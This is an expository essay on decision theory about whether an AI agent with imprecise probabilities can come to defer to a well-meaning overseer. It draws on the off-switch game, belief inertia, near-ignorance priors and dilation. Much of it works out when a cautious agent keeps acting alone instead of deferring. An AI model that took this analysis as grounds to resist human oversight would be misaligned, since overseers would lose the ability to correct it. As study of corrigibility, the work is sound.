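# Whether agents with imprecise probabilities can learn to trust benevolent overseers

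## The question, and the concepts needed to ask it

Imprecise probability models represent an agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Researchers in statistics, economics, engineering and philosophy use such models (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014), often because the evidence is too thin to support one exact number. A cautious agent with such beliefs judges each option by the lowest expected value that any distribution in its set gives. This caution protects the agent against its own ignorance, but it also makes deferring to a well-meaning overseer look like a poor option as long as one distribution in the set makes bad faith likely.

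The question is whether good conduct can change this. Suppose the agent repeatedly sees a human overseer behave well. This evidence may narrow the agent's set of probability distributions until the agent relies on the overseer, or distributions that favor distrust may remain in the set no matter how much evidence accumulates.

Earlier work studied agents with a single probability distribution. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but does not know what the human wants. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the action is worth U to the human, and she permits it exactly when U is at least 0, then waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot, and it is strictly better if the robot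 thinks U could be positive or negative. This result assumes that the human chooses well. If her choice were unrelated to U, the robot would do at least as well by acting on its own judgement. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. An agent that doubts its overseer needs evidence that the overseer will choose well, and the obvious source is the overseer's past conduct.

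### Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

A precise Bayesian is an agent with one probability distribution, which it updates by Bayes' rule and uses to compute the expected value of each option. An imprecise agent has a set of distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability it has under any distribution in the set, and an option's lower expectation is the smallest expected value it has under any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee that may have no definite opinion as a whole, even though each member has one on everything.

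The case for such sets rests partly on the difference between balanced evidence and no evidence. Suppose an observer has seen one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and has never seen a second coin tossed. A precise Bayesian may well assign heads a probability of 0.5 for both. A credal set can represent the difference by assigning only 0.5 to the tested coin and every value from 0 to 1 to the untried one. An overseer with a long, mixed record differs from a complete stranger in the same way. Defenders of precise probability reply that the difference shows up in later learning, since one more toss changes an opinion based on a hundred tosses much less than an opinion based on none. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin now, as many people do.

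Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the term Knightian uncertainty only for situations where an agent has no grounds for choosing a prior. Economists also call this ambiguity. Their learning agent can weight hypotheses and average over them, as a Bayesian does, or it can leave them unweighted and evaluate each option by the hypothesis least favourable to it.

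The standard justification for worst-case evaluation comes from economics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, black or red, in an undisclosed proportion. Many people are indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on urn A. No single distribution fits these choices, because indifference between the colours in urn B means a probability of one half for each, which makes the two urns equally good. A set of distributions can explain the preference for urn A. If a person considers every mix from 30 to 70 black balls possible in urn B, the lower expectation of a bet on either colour is 0.3 of the prize, compared with 0.5 for urn A.

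This is the maximin rule: choose the option whose lower expectation is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options as if it had a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of distributions, and preferred option f to option g exactly when

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] > min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

Most of the axioms are familiar, such as a complete and transitive ranking, but two are less so. Certainty-independence means that blending both options with the same sure outcome does not reverse their order. Uncertainty aversion means that an agent indifferent between two options never ranks a blend of them lower than either. Urn B shows the appeal of uncertainty aversion, since a half-and-half blend of a bet on black and a bet on red is worth half the prize whatever the urn contains. Someone who sees no value in such hedging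 has no reason to accept the maximin rule.

Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is that Ellsberg's pattern comes from a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet can manipulate the odds. A precise Bayesian with the same suspicion could make the same choices, so wariness towards another party does not by itself show that an agent has imprecise beliefs. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. If an agent's set of probabilities covers every bias, each bet has a lower expectation of −10. An agent that considers the bets one at a time therefore refuses both, although together they pay a certain 5. The agent can avoid this mistake by applying the maximin rule to whole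 plans instead of single bets.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem covers a single moment of choice and doesn't specify how C should change when evidence arrives. The usual answer is member-by-member conditioning, also known as the generalized Bayes rule. The agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in C that gave the evidence a positive probability, and the results form its new set. A precise Bayesian is the special case in which C has one member.

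### Environments outside the hypothesis list

Some theorists of artificial agents have a further reason to prefer sets of probabilities. A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses, and its strongest guarantees hold only if the true environment is on the list and has a probability above zero. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that this condition fails in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and other agents that may be modelling it, such as an overseer, and no agent can hold a perfect model of something more complex than itself.

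A learner with a wrong list can keep making bad predictions indefinitely. The essay describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and predicts the next toss by Laplace's rule, under which the probability of heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear in the next run.

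The essay's other example is a betting game against a powerful predictor, Omega. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega chooses which question to ask, and the player may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bet cannot influence the true answer, expects to gain at least five cents a round. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, the essay's cautious agent, has a credal set that covers every way in which Omega might choose. Any bet has a negative lower expectation for her, so she declines. This is the right decision if Omega is hostile, but if Omega picked questions by tossing a coin, she would forgo an average of five cents a round.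 The example gives her no way to find out which Omega she faces.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian agent, which means that her hypotheses specify some regularities of the environment and she assumes the worst case for the rest. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process that it could never compute. The reader described two functions that are both very hard to evaluate in general but that a single well-chosen query can distinguish. A reply called such cases contrived. On that view, it is extremely implausible that any list that people can specify and an agent can learn from contains an exact description of the universe.

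### A numerical example

A small decision problem makes the question precise. An agent must choose once between deferring to an overseer and acting alone. Deferring has a utility of 1 if the overseer acts in good faith and 0 if not. Acting alone has a utility of 0.6. Before choosing, the agent watches the overseer perform n visibly good acts, and watching does not lower the utility of either option.

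In the basic version the overseer is either benevolent, and acts in good faith when the agent defers, or ill-disposed, and does not. On any one occasion a benevolent overseer produces a visibly good act with probability 0.8, since even well-meant conduct sometimes turns out badly. An ill-disposed overseer produces one with probability 0.4. Each good act therefore favours benevolence two to one. If p is the agent's starting probability that the overseer is benevolent, Bayes' rule gives, after n good acts in a row,

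probability of benevolence = 2ⁿp / (2ⁿp + 1 − p).

This number is also the expected value of deferring, because deferring yields either 1 or 0. A precise Bayesian with p = 1/2 begins at 0.5 and would act alone. One good act raises the probability to 2/3, which is above 0.6, so the agent defers.

Now suppose an agent's credal set contains every starting probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent conditions each probability separately using the same formula, and each one rises. It then follows the maximin rule and decides using the lowest one.

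| Good acts seen | Precise Bayesian, prior 1/2 | Credal set, prior 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 to 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.64 to 0.99 |

The cautious agent defers after four good acts instead of one. So imprecision alone does not rule out learning to rely on someone, though it makes the learning slower in this version.

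### Trust as reliance

In this problem, the agent counts as trusting the overseer when the worst-case value of deferring exceeds 0.6. For a precise Bayesian, the worst-case value is the expected value.

Trust defined this way is a kind of reliance, but the word usually means more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier argued that a person who trusts can be betrayed, whereas a person who merely relies on something, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. She attributed the difference to an expectation of goodwill. The definition used for the agent is closer to what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, on which people trust whenever they judge the risk of relying on someone to be low. Critics object that these views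 fail to distinguish trust from reliance. Although the definition would be a poor account of friendship, it is adequate for the decision problem, because the payoff depends only on what the overseer does, and motives matter only as a guide to that.

Trust in this sense also doesn't require believing that harm is impossible. The philosopher Richard Holton observed that to rely on something happening, a person needs only to plan on it, and may doubt that it will happen. After four good acts, the cautious agent defers even though one member of its set still assigns bad faith a probability of 0.36. The definition leaves out therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car hoping to make the teenager more responsible, but in the example deferring has no effect on the overseer's character.

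### Three sources of lasting suspicion

Suspicion can outlast a good record for different reasons, and small changes to the example separate them.

**The prior set.** The cautious agent needed four good acts because its lowest starting probability was 0.1. It would need eight if the lowest were 0.01, and eleven if it were 0.001. The number grows slowly because each good act doubles the odds. But if the set includes a starting probability of 0, that probability stays at 0 after any number of good acts, so the worst case never improves. This happens with a vacuous prior, which is the set of all distributions.

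**The meaning of the signals.** Suppose that the agent has a precise prior of 1/2 but does not know how often an ill-disposed overseer would produce a good act. If the rate could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, then in the worst case each good act favours benevolence by only 8 to 7, and the agent again needs four of them. If the rate could be as high as 0.8, the set includes a mimic, an ill-disposed overseer that produces good acts as often as a benevolent one would. The lower probability of benevolence then stays at 0.5 however many good acts the agent sees, so the agent would need evidence that a mimic could not, or would not, produce.

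**Conduct that may change.** An overseer who has always been benevolent might still act differently when the agent defers, perhaps because the stakes are higher. Let q be the lower probability that the overseer has been benevolent so far, and c the highest probability, over the set, that a benevolent overseer stops acting benevolently when the agent defers. If these two probabilities can vary independently across the set, the worst-case value of deferring is q(1 − c). With a precise prior of 1/2 and c = 0.3, the agent needs three good acts instead of one before it defers. With c at 0.4 or above, it never defers, even if it becomes certain that the overseer has been benevolent so far, because the remaining doubt is about an act the overseer has not yet performed.

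## Theorems on whether good conduct can narrow a credal set

Under a vacuous prior, the lower probability that an overseer is benevolent stays at 0 however many good acts the agent observes. Dropping the distributions that give benevolence a probability of 0 does not help, because the set still contains priors arbitrarily close to 0. An agent with a single precise prior strictly between 0 and 1 would learn from the same evidence, but the credal set does not narrow. Philosophers call this failure belief inertia. Several theorems establish when it occurs and how much an agent must assume to avoid it.

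### Vacuous priors

An agent that knows nothing about its overseer has a reason to start from a vacuous prior. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, describe two principles for a state of ignorance. The symmetry principle requires the agent to treat all outcomes alike. The embedding principle requires that an outcome's probability not depend on how finely the agent divides the alternatives. A single distribution cannot satisfy both. If the agent distinguishes only good faith from bad faith, symmetry gives good faith a probability of 1/2. If the agent divides bad faith into malice and negligence, symmetry gives good faith 1/3. Peter Walley proved that the vacuous model is the only coherent one that satisfies both principles.

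Walley also showed that vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs, whatever the type and amount of data. For any record of conduct that either a benevolent or an ill-disposed overseer could have produced, the set of all distributions includes one that assigns probability 1 to a benevolent overseer with that record, and another that assigns probability 1 to an ill-disposed overseer with the same record. Conditioning on the record changes neither distribution, because both already gave it probability 1, so the probability of benevolence still ranges from 0 to 1.

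This argument relies on strange distributions that foresaw the whole record. But inertia does not need them, as Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, shows with an urn. Either all the marbles in the urn are green, or exactly one tenth of them are. The agent has no information about which is true, so its probability for "all green" covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. Every member of the set agrees on the chance of drawing a green marble under each hypothesis. If a member gives "all green" the probability p, then after one green draw it gives

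p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

A member at 0.5 rises to 0.91. However, the formula is continuous and increasing, and it equals 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1. So for every number between 0 and 1, some member moves to that number after the draw, and the interval stays the same. The same holds after each further draw. After Rinard's agent sees four billion green marbles in a row, its lower probability for "all green" is still 0. An agent that starts with the open interval, which excludes 0 and 1, also ends with it.

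The basic version of the overseer problem has the same structure as the urn, but with a factor of two per good act instead of ten per marble. After ten good acts, the member that started at 1/1025 has reached 0.5, and members that started lower are still below 0.5. After a hundred good acts, the member at 0.5 started at about 8 in 10³¹. Any given member will exceed 0.6 after enough good acts, but the maximin rule requires all members to exceed it, and there is no number of good acts after which they all do.

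In *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, Bickis describes coordinates in which conditioning shifts every prior in a set by the same amount, so the set moves without changing shape. For the overseer problem, the coordinate is the logarithm of the odds of benevolence. If a good act is twice as likely from a benevolent overseer as from one who is not, each good act adds 1 to the base-2 log odds of every prior. The set of all priors strictly between 0 and 1 covers the entire line of log odds, so this shift leaves the set unchanged.

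### Near-ignorance when the agent can see good faith

Walley's own remedy was a weaker state he called near-ignorance, in which the prior is vacuous about the next outcome but not about everything. The best-known example is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which requires a slightly different version of the overseer problem. Suppose the overseer acts in good faith with the same unknown chance θ on each occasion, rather than having a fixed character. The agent wants to know the probability that the overseer will act in good faith next time, when the agent will defer to it. Suppose also, for now, that the agent can see whether each past act was in good faith.

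A Dirichlet density is a standard kind of distribution over unknown chances, and with only two outcomes it is a beta distribution. Each one in the model has two parameters, s and t. The number t is the starting probability of good faith, and s determines how strongly the distribution resists new evidence. It works like a number of imaginary past acts, of which a share t were in good faith. The model fixes s and includes every t strictly between 0 and 1. After n acts, of which h were in good faith, a member gives the next act

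probability of good faith = (st + h) / (s + n).

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, uses the same formula in different notation for a family he calls learning priors. He rewrites it as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the starting probability, with weights n/(n + s) and s/(n + s). As n grows, the weight on the observed frequency approaches 1, so each of these priors converges on the true chance if the acts are independent.

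Before the agent has seen anything, the lower probability of good faith is 0 and the upper is 1, as with a vacuous prior. Suppose s = 2 and all n acts have been in good faith. The worst case is a member with t close to 0, for which both imaginary acts were in bad faith, so the lower probability is n/(n + 2). This gives 0.33 after one act, 0.5 after two, exactly 0.6 after three and 0.67 after four. The agent therefore defers after the fourth act. If one act in the record was in bad faith, the agent needs five good ones, which bring the lower probability to 0.625. A larger s makes the agent slower to defer. With s = 10, it needs sixteen good acts in a row. Bradley regards this speed as arguably a matter of epistemic taste rather than rationality.

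Good conduct can narrow this set because the model rules out some priors from the beginning. The product θ(1 − θ) is the probability that the overseer acts in good faith on one occasion and in bad faith on the next. A fully vacuous prior allows any value up to 0.25, but with s = 2, no member of the imprecise Dirichlet model puts it above 1/6. The agent claims to know nothing about the next act, but it has assumed that the overseer is fairly consistent, and this assumption makes past acts relevant to future ones.

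It also explains why the most suspicious members change their predictions so fast. A member with a starting probability of one in a million has nearly all its weight on values of θ very close to 0. An act in good faith cannot happen at θ = 0, so observing one removes nearly all the weight near 0 and leaves the rest spread over much higher values. A single act raises this member's probability to about one third.

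### Near-ignorance when good faith is hidden

An agent usually sees an overseer's acts rather than its motives, and an act done in bad faith can look good. Piatti and his co-authors prove that the remedy can fail completely when the evidence is indirect in this way.

In their setting, each occasion has a hidden state and an observable signal. The hidden states are independent draws with an unknown chance, and the agent knows exactly how probable each signal is in each state. Let s now stand for the whole sequence of signals, and let f be any bounded, continuous function of the unknown chances θ that the agent wants to estimate. To predict the next act, it takes f(θ) = θ. Their Theorem 2 has two halves:

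- If the prior upper expectation of f is the largest value f can take, and the probability of the signals, P(s | θ), is positive at every θ where f takes that value and continuous near those points, then the upper expectation is the same after the signals as before.
- If the prior lower expectation of f is the smallest value f can take, and P(s | θ) is positive and continuous in the same way where f takes that value, then the lower expectation does not change either.

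Corollary 3 follows directly. If P(s | θ) is continuous and positive for every θ, then an agent that is wholly ignorant about any quantity before the signals remains wholly ignorant about it afterwards. The result applies to every near-ignorance prior, not only the imprecise Dirichlet model.

The proof depends on near-certain priors inside the set. For the lower expectation of f to equal its minimum, the set must contain priors whose expectations are arbitrarily close to that minimum. Such priors must have almost all their weight near the points where f is smallest. Conditioning multiplies the weight at each θ by P(s | θ), which is at least some positive number near those points and at most 1 elsewhere. So for any fixed body of evidence, the set contains priors with so little weight elsewhere that their expectations stay close to the minimum after conditioning.

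Piatti and colleagues illustrate this with a medical test. The hidden state is whether a person is ill, θ is the share of ill people in an infinite population, and the test sometimes errs in both directions. Let a be the probability that a healthy person tests positive and b the probability that an ill person tests negative. Then

P(positive | θ) = (1 − b)θ + a(1 − θ),

P(negative | θ) = bθ + (1 − a)(1 − θ).

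Both are above 0 for every θ from 0 to 1, and so is the probability of any sequence of results. An agent with a near-ignorance prior can test ten thousand people, get only negative results, and still assign the next person a probability of illness anywhere from 0 to 1. Signals on a continuous scale do not help if every value is possible in every state, as with normally distributed measurements.

Suppose, as before, that the overseer's acts look good with probability 0.8 when done in good faith and 0.4 when done in bad faith. The probability of n good-looking acts is then (0.4 + 0.4θ)ⁿ. At θ = 0 this is 0.4ⁿ, which is positive, so the lower probability of good faith is 0 for every n. With s = 2, the member that starts at one in a million reaches only about 6 in 100,000 after ten good-looking acts, compared with about 0.83 after ten acts that the agent can see were in good faith.

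Better signals solve the problem only if they are perfect. If an act in bad faith looked good only one time in a million, the probability of the record at θ = 0 would still be positive, and priors with even less initial weight on good faith would still leave its posterior probability low. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the work, calls it striking that any imperfection, however tiny, blocks learning. A statistician with a single prior can safely ignore a very small error rate, but an agent with a near-ignorance prior learns if it ignores the error and fails to learn if it models the error correctly. The 2009 paper concludes that the size of an error matters only relative to the weakness of the prior beliefs.

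An agent might try to avoid the theorem by predicting whether acts will look good instead of whether they are in good faith. The 2009 paper examines three ways to do this. One keeps the link between appearance and motive, which in the overseer problem confines the chance of a good-looking act to between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent's lower and upper probabilities that the next act will look good stay at exactly those values whatever it sees, so it cannot learn even about appearances. Another applies the imprecise Dirichlet model to appearances and then infers motives from the results. This is inconsistent and can produce impossible probabilities. With s = 2, the lower probability of good faith would be −0.17 after one good-looking act and 1.27 after twenty.

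The third way is to treat appearances as the thing of interest. The agent then learns as before and defers after four acts, but it has assumed away the possibility that worried it, so it would also come to trust a mimic. The paper notes that most people who apply the imprecise Dirichlet model do something like this and often get useful results. It leaves open how to reconcile the theorem with this practical success.

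### Signals that bad faith could never produce

Piatti and his co-authors also identify exactly when learning is possible in the imprecise Dirichlet model for signals with finitely many values (Theorem 7). If every signal is possible in every hidden state, the lower probability that any given state occurs next time stays at 0 and the upper probability stays at 1. A state's upper probability falls below 1 if and only if the agent has seen a signal that the state could never produce. Its lower probability rises above 0 if and only if the agent has seen a signal that only that state can produce.

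Good conduct therefore raises the lower probability of good faith only if some of it would be impossible in bad faith. When s = 2, one such act raises that probability from 0 to at least a third, and four are enough for the agent to defer, however many ambiguous good-looking acts occur between them. In the basic version of the problem, where the overseer's character is fixed, one such act is enough. Every member of the credal set that assigned benevolence a positive probability now assigns it 1, and any member that assigned it 0 also assigned the evidence 0 and drops out.

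The two conditions in the theorem can also combine so that a near-ignorant agent can learn to distrust the overseer but not to trust it. Suppose that an act in good faith always looks good, while one in bad faith looks good 40 per cent of the time. A single bad-looking act then proves bad faith and lowers the upper probability of good faith. A good-looking act could have been done in either good or bad faith, so the lower probability of good faith stays at 0.

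The exception is hard to use because the theorem takes the signal probabilities as known. The agent must be certain that an ill-disposed overseer could not produce the signal by fraud, by luck or for reasons of its own. A large sacrifice or a disclosure of private records may be very unlikely from such an overseer, but the exception requires it to be impossible. An agent with no idea of its overseer's motives would need to know an unusual amount to say what an ill-disposed overseer could never do.

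### Leaving out the most suspicious priors

The other way to restore learning is to shrink the set. Piatti and his co-authors suggest excluding any prior within some distance of the near-certain ones. The distance can be as small as one likes, and their preliminary experiments indicated that learning then becomes possible.

If the overseer has a fixed character and the agent restricts the starting probability of benevolence to between 0.01 and 0.99, the agent defers after eight good acts, as before, because its lower probability is 0.56 after seven and 0.72 after eight. On the logarithmic scale, the set is now a segment from −6.6 to 6.6 instead of an infinite line, and eight good acts move its left end past the threshold for deferring, which is odds of 1.5, or about 0.6 on this scale. The segment's length stays the same, so the range of probabilities narrows only because equal distances on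 this scale correspond to smaller differences in probability closer to 1.

The same restriction also works, but more slowly, if the overseer has an unknown chance of acting in good faith on each occasion and the agent sees only how the acts look. The table gives the lower probability of good faith, with s = 2 wherever the imprecise Dirichlet model applies.

| Good acts seen | Good faith visible, all starting values | Good faith hidden, all starting values | Good faith hidden, starting values 0.01 to 0.99 | Fixed character, starting values 0.01 to 0.99 |
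|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

When the overseer's motives are hidden and its disposition can vary, the agent first defers after fourteen good acts. Evidence accumulates more slowly here because the agent has to estimate a chance of good conduct that could be anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than distinguish between two known types.

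A limit on starting probabilities is not always enough, however. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias whose tosses the agent can see. The philosopher James Joyce had suggested, without endorsing the idea, that an agent could learn in this case if it excluded priors that give no weight to some range of biases and required each remaining prior's probability of heads to lie in an interval that stops short of 0 and 1. Vallinder proves that these restrictions are not enough. For any such interval, any finite sequence of tosses and any value inside the interval, some permitted prior gives exactly that value as the probability of heads after the tosses. The tosses can therefore add values outside the interval to the agent's set, but they cannot remove any inside it.

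His proof uses highly concentrated beta distributions. In the overseer's case, one member of the set might start with a 0.019 probability of good faith and a prior weight equal to a million observed acts. After a thousand openly observed acts, all in good faith, its probability rises only to 0.02. If the set includes members with arbitrarily large prior weights, the lower probability stays at the bottom of the interval forever. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this by fixing the prior weight, s.

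Vallinder suggests that an agent could learn if its set contained only beta distributions whose parameters, α and β, are within a fixed ratio of each other. This seems to be a mistake, because the ratio limits the starting probability, α/(α + β), but not the resistance, α + β. If neither parameter may be more than four times the other, the set still includes the distribution with α = 200,000 and β = 800,000, which starts at 0.2 and is at 0.201 after a thousand acts in good faith. Limiting α + β does work when good faith is visible. If the sum may not exceed 100, the lower probability after n such acts is n/(n + 100), and the agent defers after 151 of them. With hidden motives, the agent needs both a limit on resistance and a lowest starting probability above 0.

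### What could justify the exclusion

These repairs are mathematically easy, but each one removes distributions that no evidence has ruled out. Piatti and his co-authors call this the main difficulty with their proposal, since they know of no principle for choosing a particular minimum distance.

The difficulty is greatest for people who adopt credal sets on evidential grounds. Joyce argued that an agent's set should contain all and only the distributions compatible with its evidence, and he accepted belief inertia for the coin of unknown bias. He wrote that an agent that knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how tosses should change its opinions. On this view, an agent without any information about its overseer would not be making an error if a thousand good acts did not change its opinion of the overseer, because it would lack the opinions that make good acts informative.

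Vallinder replies that Joyce cannot limit this concession to unusual cases. Before an agent has any evidence, the requirement to include every compatible distribution excludes almost none. Familiar rules constrain conditional probabilities. For instance, an agent that learns the chance of an event should adopt that chance as its probability. But these rules don't constrain how probable each chance is to begin with, so the agent's prior for every contingent proposition is as wide as possible. The agent can narrow this range by learning that the proposition is true or by learning its chance. But agents seldom learn chances directly, and inferring them from physical symmetries requires confidence in a physical theory, which is itself a contingent proposition. Vallinder concludes that the agent stays maximally imprecise about everything that its evidence does not logically settle.

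One step in this argument applies directly to overseers. To narrow its beliefs by deferring to an expert, an agent must first know that the person is an expert, but its probability for that proposition also runs from 0 to 1. An agent therefore cannot escape inertia by relying on an overseer unless it has already escaped inertia in its beliefs about the overseer.

Vallinder takes this as a decisive reason to reject the strict evidential view, though not credal sets themselves. He prefers either to let agents choose their prior sets partly by taste or to attach weights to the members of a set, so that evidence can change the weights even when the range stays the same. He also considers discarding members that gave the evidence too low a probability, but objects that this too goes beyond the evidence. Later work on learning under ambiguity develops that approach further. The basic maximin rule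 does not use weights, so weights would help the agent in the overseer problem only if it also adopted a different decision rule.

Rinard disputes the starting point, arguing that having no evidence is itself a reason to be far from certain, which already excludes some distributions. Suppose an agent knows that one urn contains a million marbles, all green except for one white, and knows nothing about the colours in a second urn. In her view, it should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn. On the usual reading of credal sets, an agent is definitely more confident of one thing than of another only if every member of its set gives the first a higher probability. Every member must then give green from the second urn a probability below 0.999999, so the range of those probabilities cannot be even the open interval from 0 to 1. She adds that this does not exclude any hypothesis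 about the urn's contents, because a member can give a non-negligible probability to all the marbles being green without making it almost certain that the next one will be.

The same comparison would give the overseer a minimum starting probability. If the agent should be less confident that an unknown overseer is ill-disposed than that a marble from the first urn is green, every member of the set must give benevolence a probability of more than one in a million. An agent with a fixed-character model and this minimum defers after twenty-one good acts. A defender of the wide interval could deny that the agent must accept the comparison. The argument also gives only a bound on the set, not its exact edge. Rinard thinks no exact edge can be right, because some numbers are clearly too low to be the agent's probability but there is no sharp point at which they stop being too low. She therefore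 prefers to read an interval as excluding the numbers outside it and leaving open the status of those inside, so several intervals can correctly describe the same state of mind.

The maximin rule needs a definite lowest value, but if the overseer's character is fixed, the exact value matters little. Two of the intervals that Rinard accepts as descriptions of the same opinion begin at 0.00001 and 0.000011, and an agent with either one defers after eighteen good acts. Even a minimum of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would require only 998. Halving the minimum adds about one good act to the number required, so people who disagree about how suspicious an agent may be at the start will often agree about an overseer with a long record. This result depends on each good act favouring benevolence by a known factor, and it no longer holds if the agent thinks the overseer could be a mimic.

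In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) defends exclusion on different grounds. Joyce's suggestion and Vallinder's criticism both concern whether individual members of the set are defective. Moss argues that some rules of rationality apply to a set as a whole, just as a group can lift a piano that no member lifts alone. Philosophers already accept that a rational agent should not hold an opinion that no evidence could change. Nobody derives this rule for precise agents from anything more basic, so she sees no need to derive the corresponding rule for credal sets from rules about their members. On this account, an inert set is irrational because no evidence could change the opinion it represents, even if nothing is wrong with any distribution in it.

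This would justify choosing some minimum but not any particular one, since every minimum above 0 removes the inertia in the fixed-character case. The rule also depends on what evidence the agent might receive, because Moss defines a set as inert relative to a particular body of possible evidence. An agent that responds only to proof of good faith is stubborn if it will only ever see acts that look good, but not if it may one day inspect the overseer's motives directly.

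Bradley views credal sets more favourably. He says any rational opinion should avoid sure losses, learn from evidence, and ignore irrelevant differences in how a problem is described. He argues that some imprecise models meet these aims better than precise ones, and that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise models. He also shows that a precise agent can fail to learn if it pursues symmetry too far. If an agent gives every sequence of good and bad acts the same probability, it treats each act as independent of the others, and twenty good acts leave the probability of a twenty-first at one half. Precise agents therefore also have to favour some patterns over others before they can learn. But agents with his learning priors observe the outcomes they predict, so these priors do not by themselves solve the problem raised by the theorem about hidden states.

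Choosing a prior is even harder when the evidence arrives before the agent has thought of the hypothesis. Suppose an agent has watched eight good acts before it occurs to it that the overseer might be ill-disposed, so it has no earlier probability for this idea to update. If it now admits every value from 0 to 1, the eight acts do nothing to narrow that range. If it instead asks what range it would have started with and settles on 0.01 to 0.99, the eight acts are enough for it to defer. Vallinder's account of priors favours the second procedure, because he treats a prior set as a statement of the agent's standards for judging evidence rather than a record of what it believed earlier. The agent must still decide how suspicious those standards should be, now knowing which answer would lead it to defer.

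## Theorems on dilation: when an overseer's message widens uncertainty

In the examples so far, the agent only watched the overseer act. When a good act changed the probability of benevolence at all, the change was in the same direction under every distribution in the agent's credal set. An overseer can also tell the agent something. If the overseer is honest under some distributions and a liar under others, the same message raises a probability under some and lowers it under others. The agent's interval for that probability can therefore widen, and sometimes it widens whatever the overseer says, which statisticians call dilation.

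### A report that widens the interval either way

Suppose every distribution in the agent's credal set assigns probability 0.8 to an action being safe. The overseer reports either "safe" or "unsafe". The report is true with probability r, whether or not the action is safe, and the agent knows only that r lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

The overseer reports "safe" in two cases: the action is safe and the report is true, or the action is unsafe and the report is false. For a given r, Bayes' rule therefore gives

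P(safe | "safe") = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)),

P(safe | "unsafe") = 0.8(1 − r) / (0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r).

| Probability r that the report is true | Probability of safety after "safe" | Probability of safety after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

Before the report, the agent has an exact probability of 0.8. If the report is "safe", the probability becomes an interval from 0.63 to 0.97, and if it is "unsafe", an interval from 0.31 to 0.90. Both intervals contain 0.8, so the agent can tell in advance that listening will leave it less certain.

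The cause is easier to see in odds. A report of "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by r/(1 − r), and a report of "unsafe" divides them by the same factor. This factor is above 1 when r is above one half and below 1 when r is below it. If the agent's range for r extends to both sides of one half, either report raises some of its probabilities of safety and lowers others. A wider range for r spreads these probabilities further apart. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of safety would range from 0 to 1 after either report.

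### The condition for dilation

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of the phenomenon, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, in 1993. Their results concern an event E and a partition, which is a list of possible observations of which exactly one will occur. The partition dilates E if, for every observation H on the list,

lower P(E | H) < lower P(E) ≤ upper P(E) < upper P(E | H).

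Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, restate and prove the main theorems, which all concern correlation between E and H:

- If the partition dilates E, then for each H, any distribution that attains the lower probability of E given H makes E and H negatively correlated. Any distribution that attains the upper probability makes them positively correlated.
- Dilation is certain if, for each H, some distribution that attains the lower probability of E makes E and H negatively correlated, and some distribution that attains the upper probability makes them positively correlated.
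- If the credal set is closed and convex and the partition dilates E, then for each H the set also contains a distribution under which E and H are independent.

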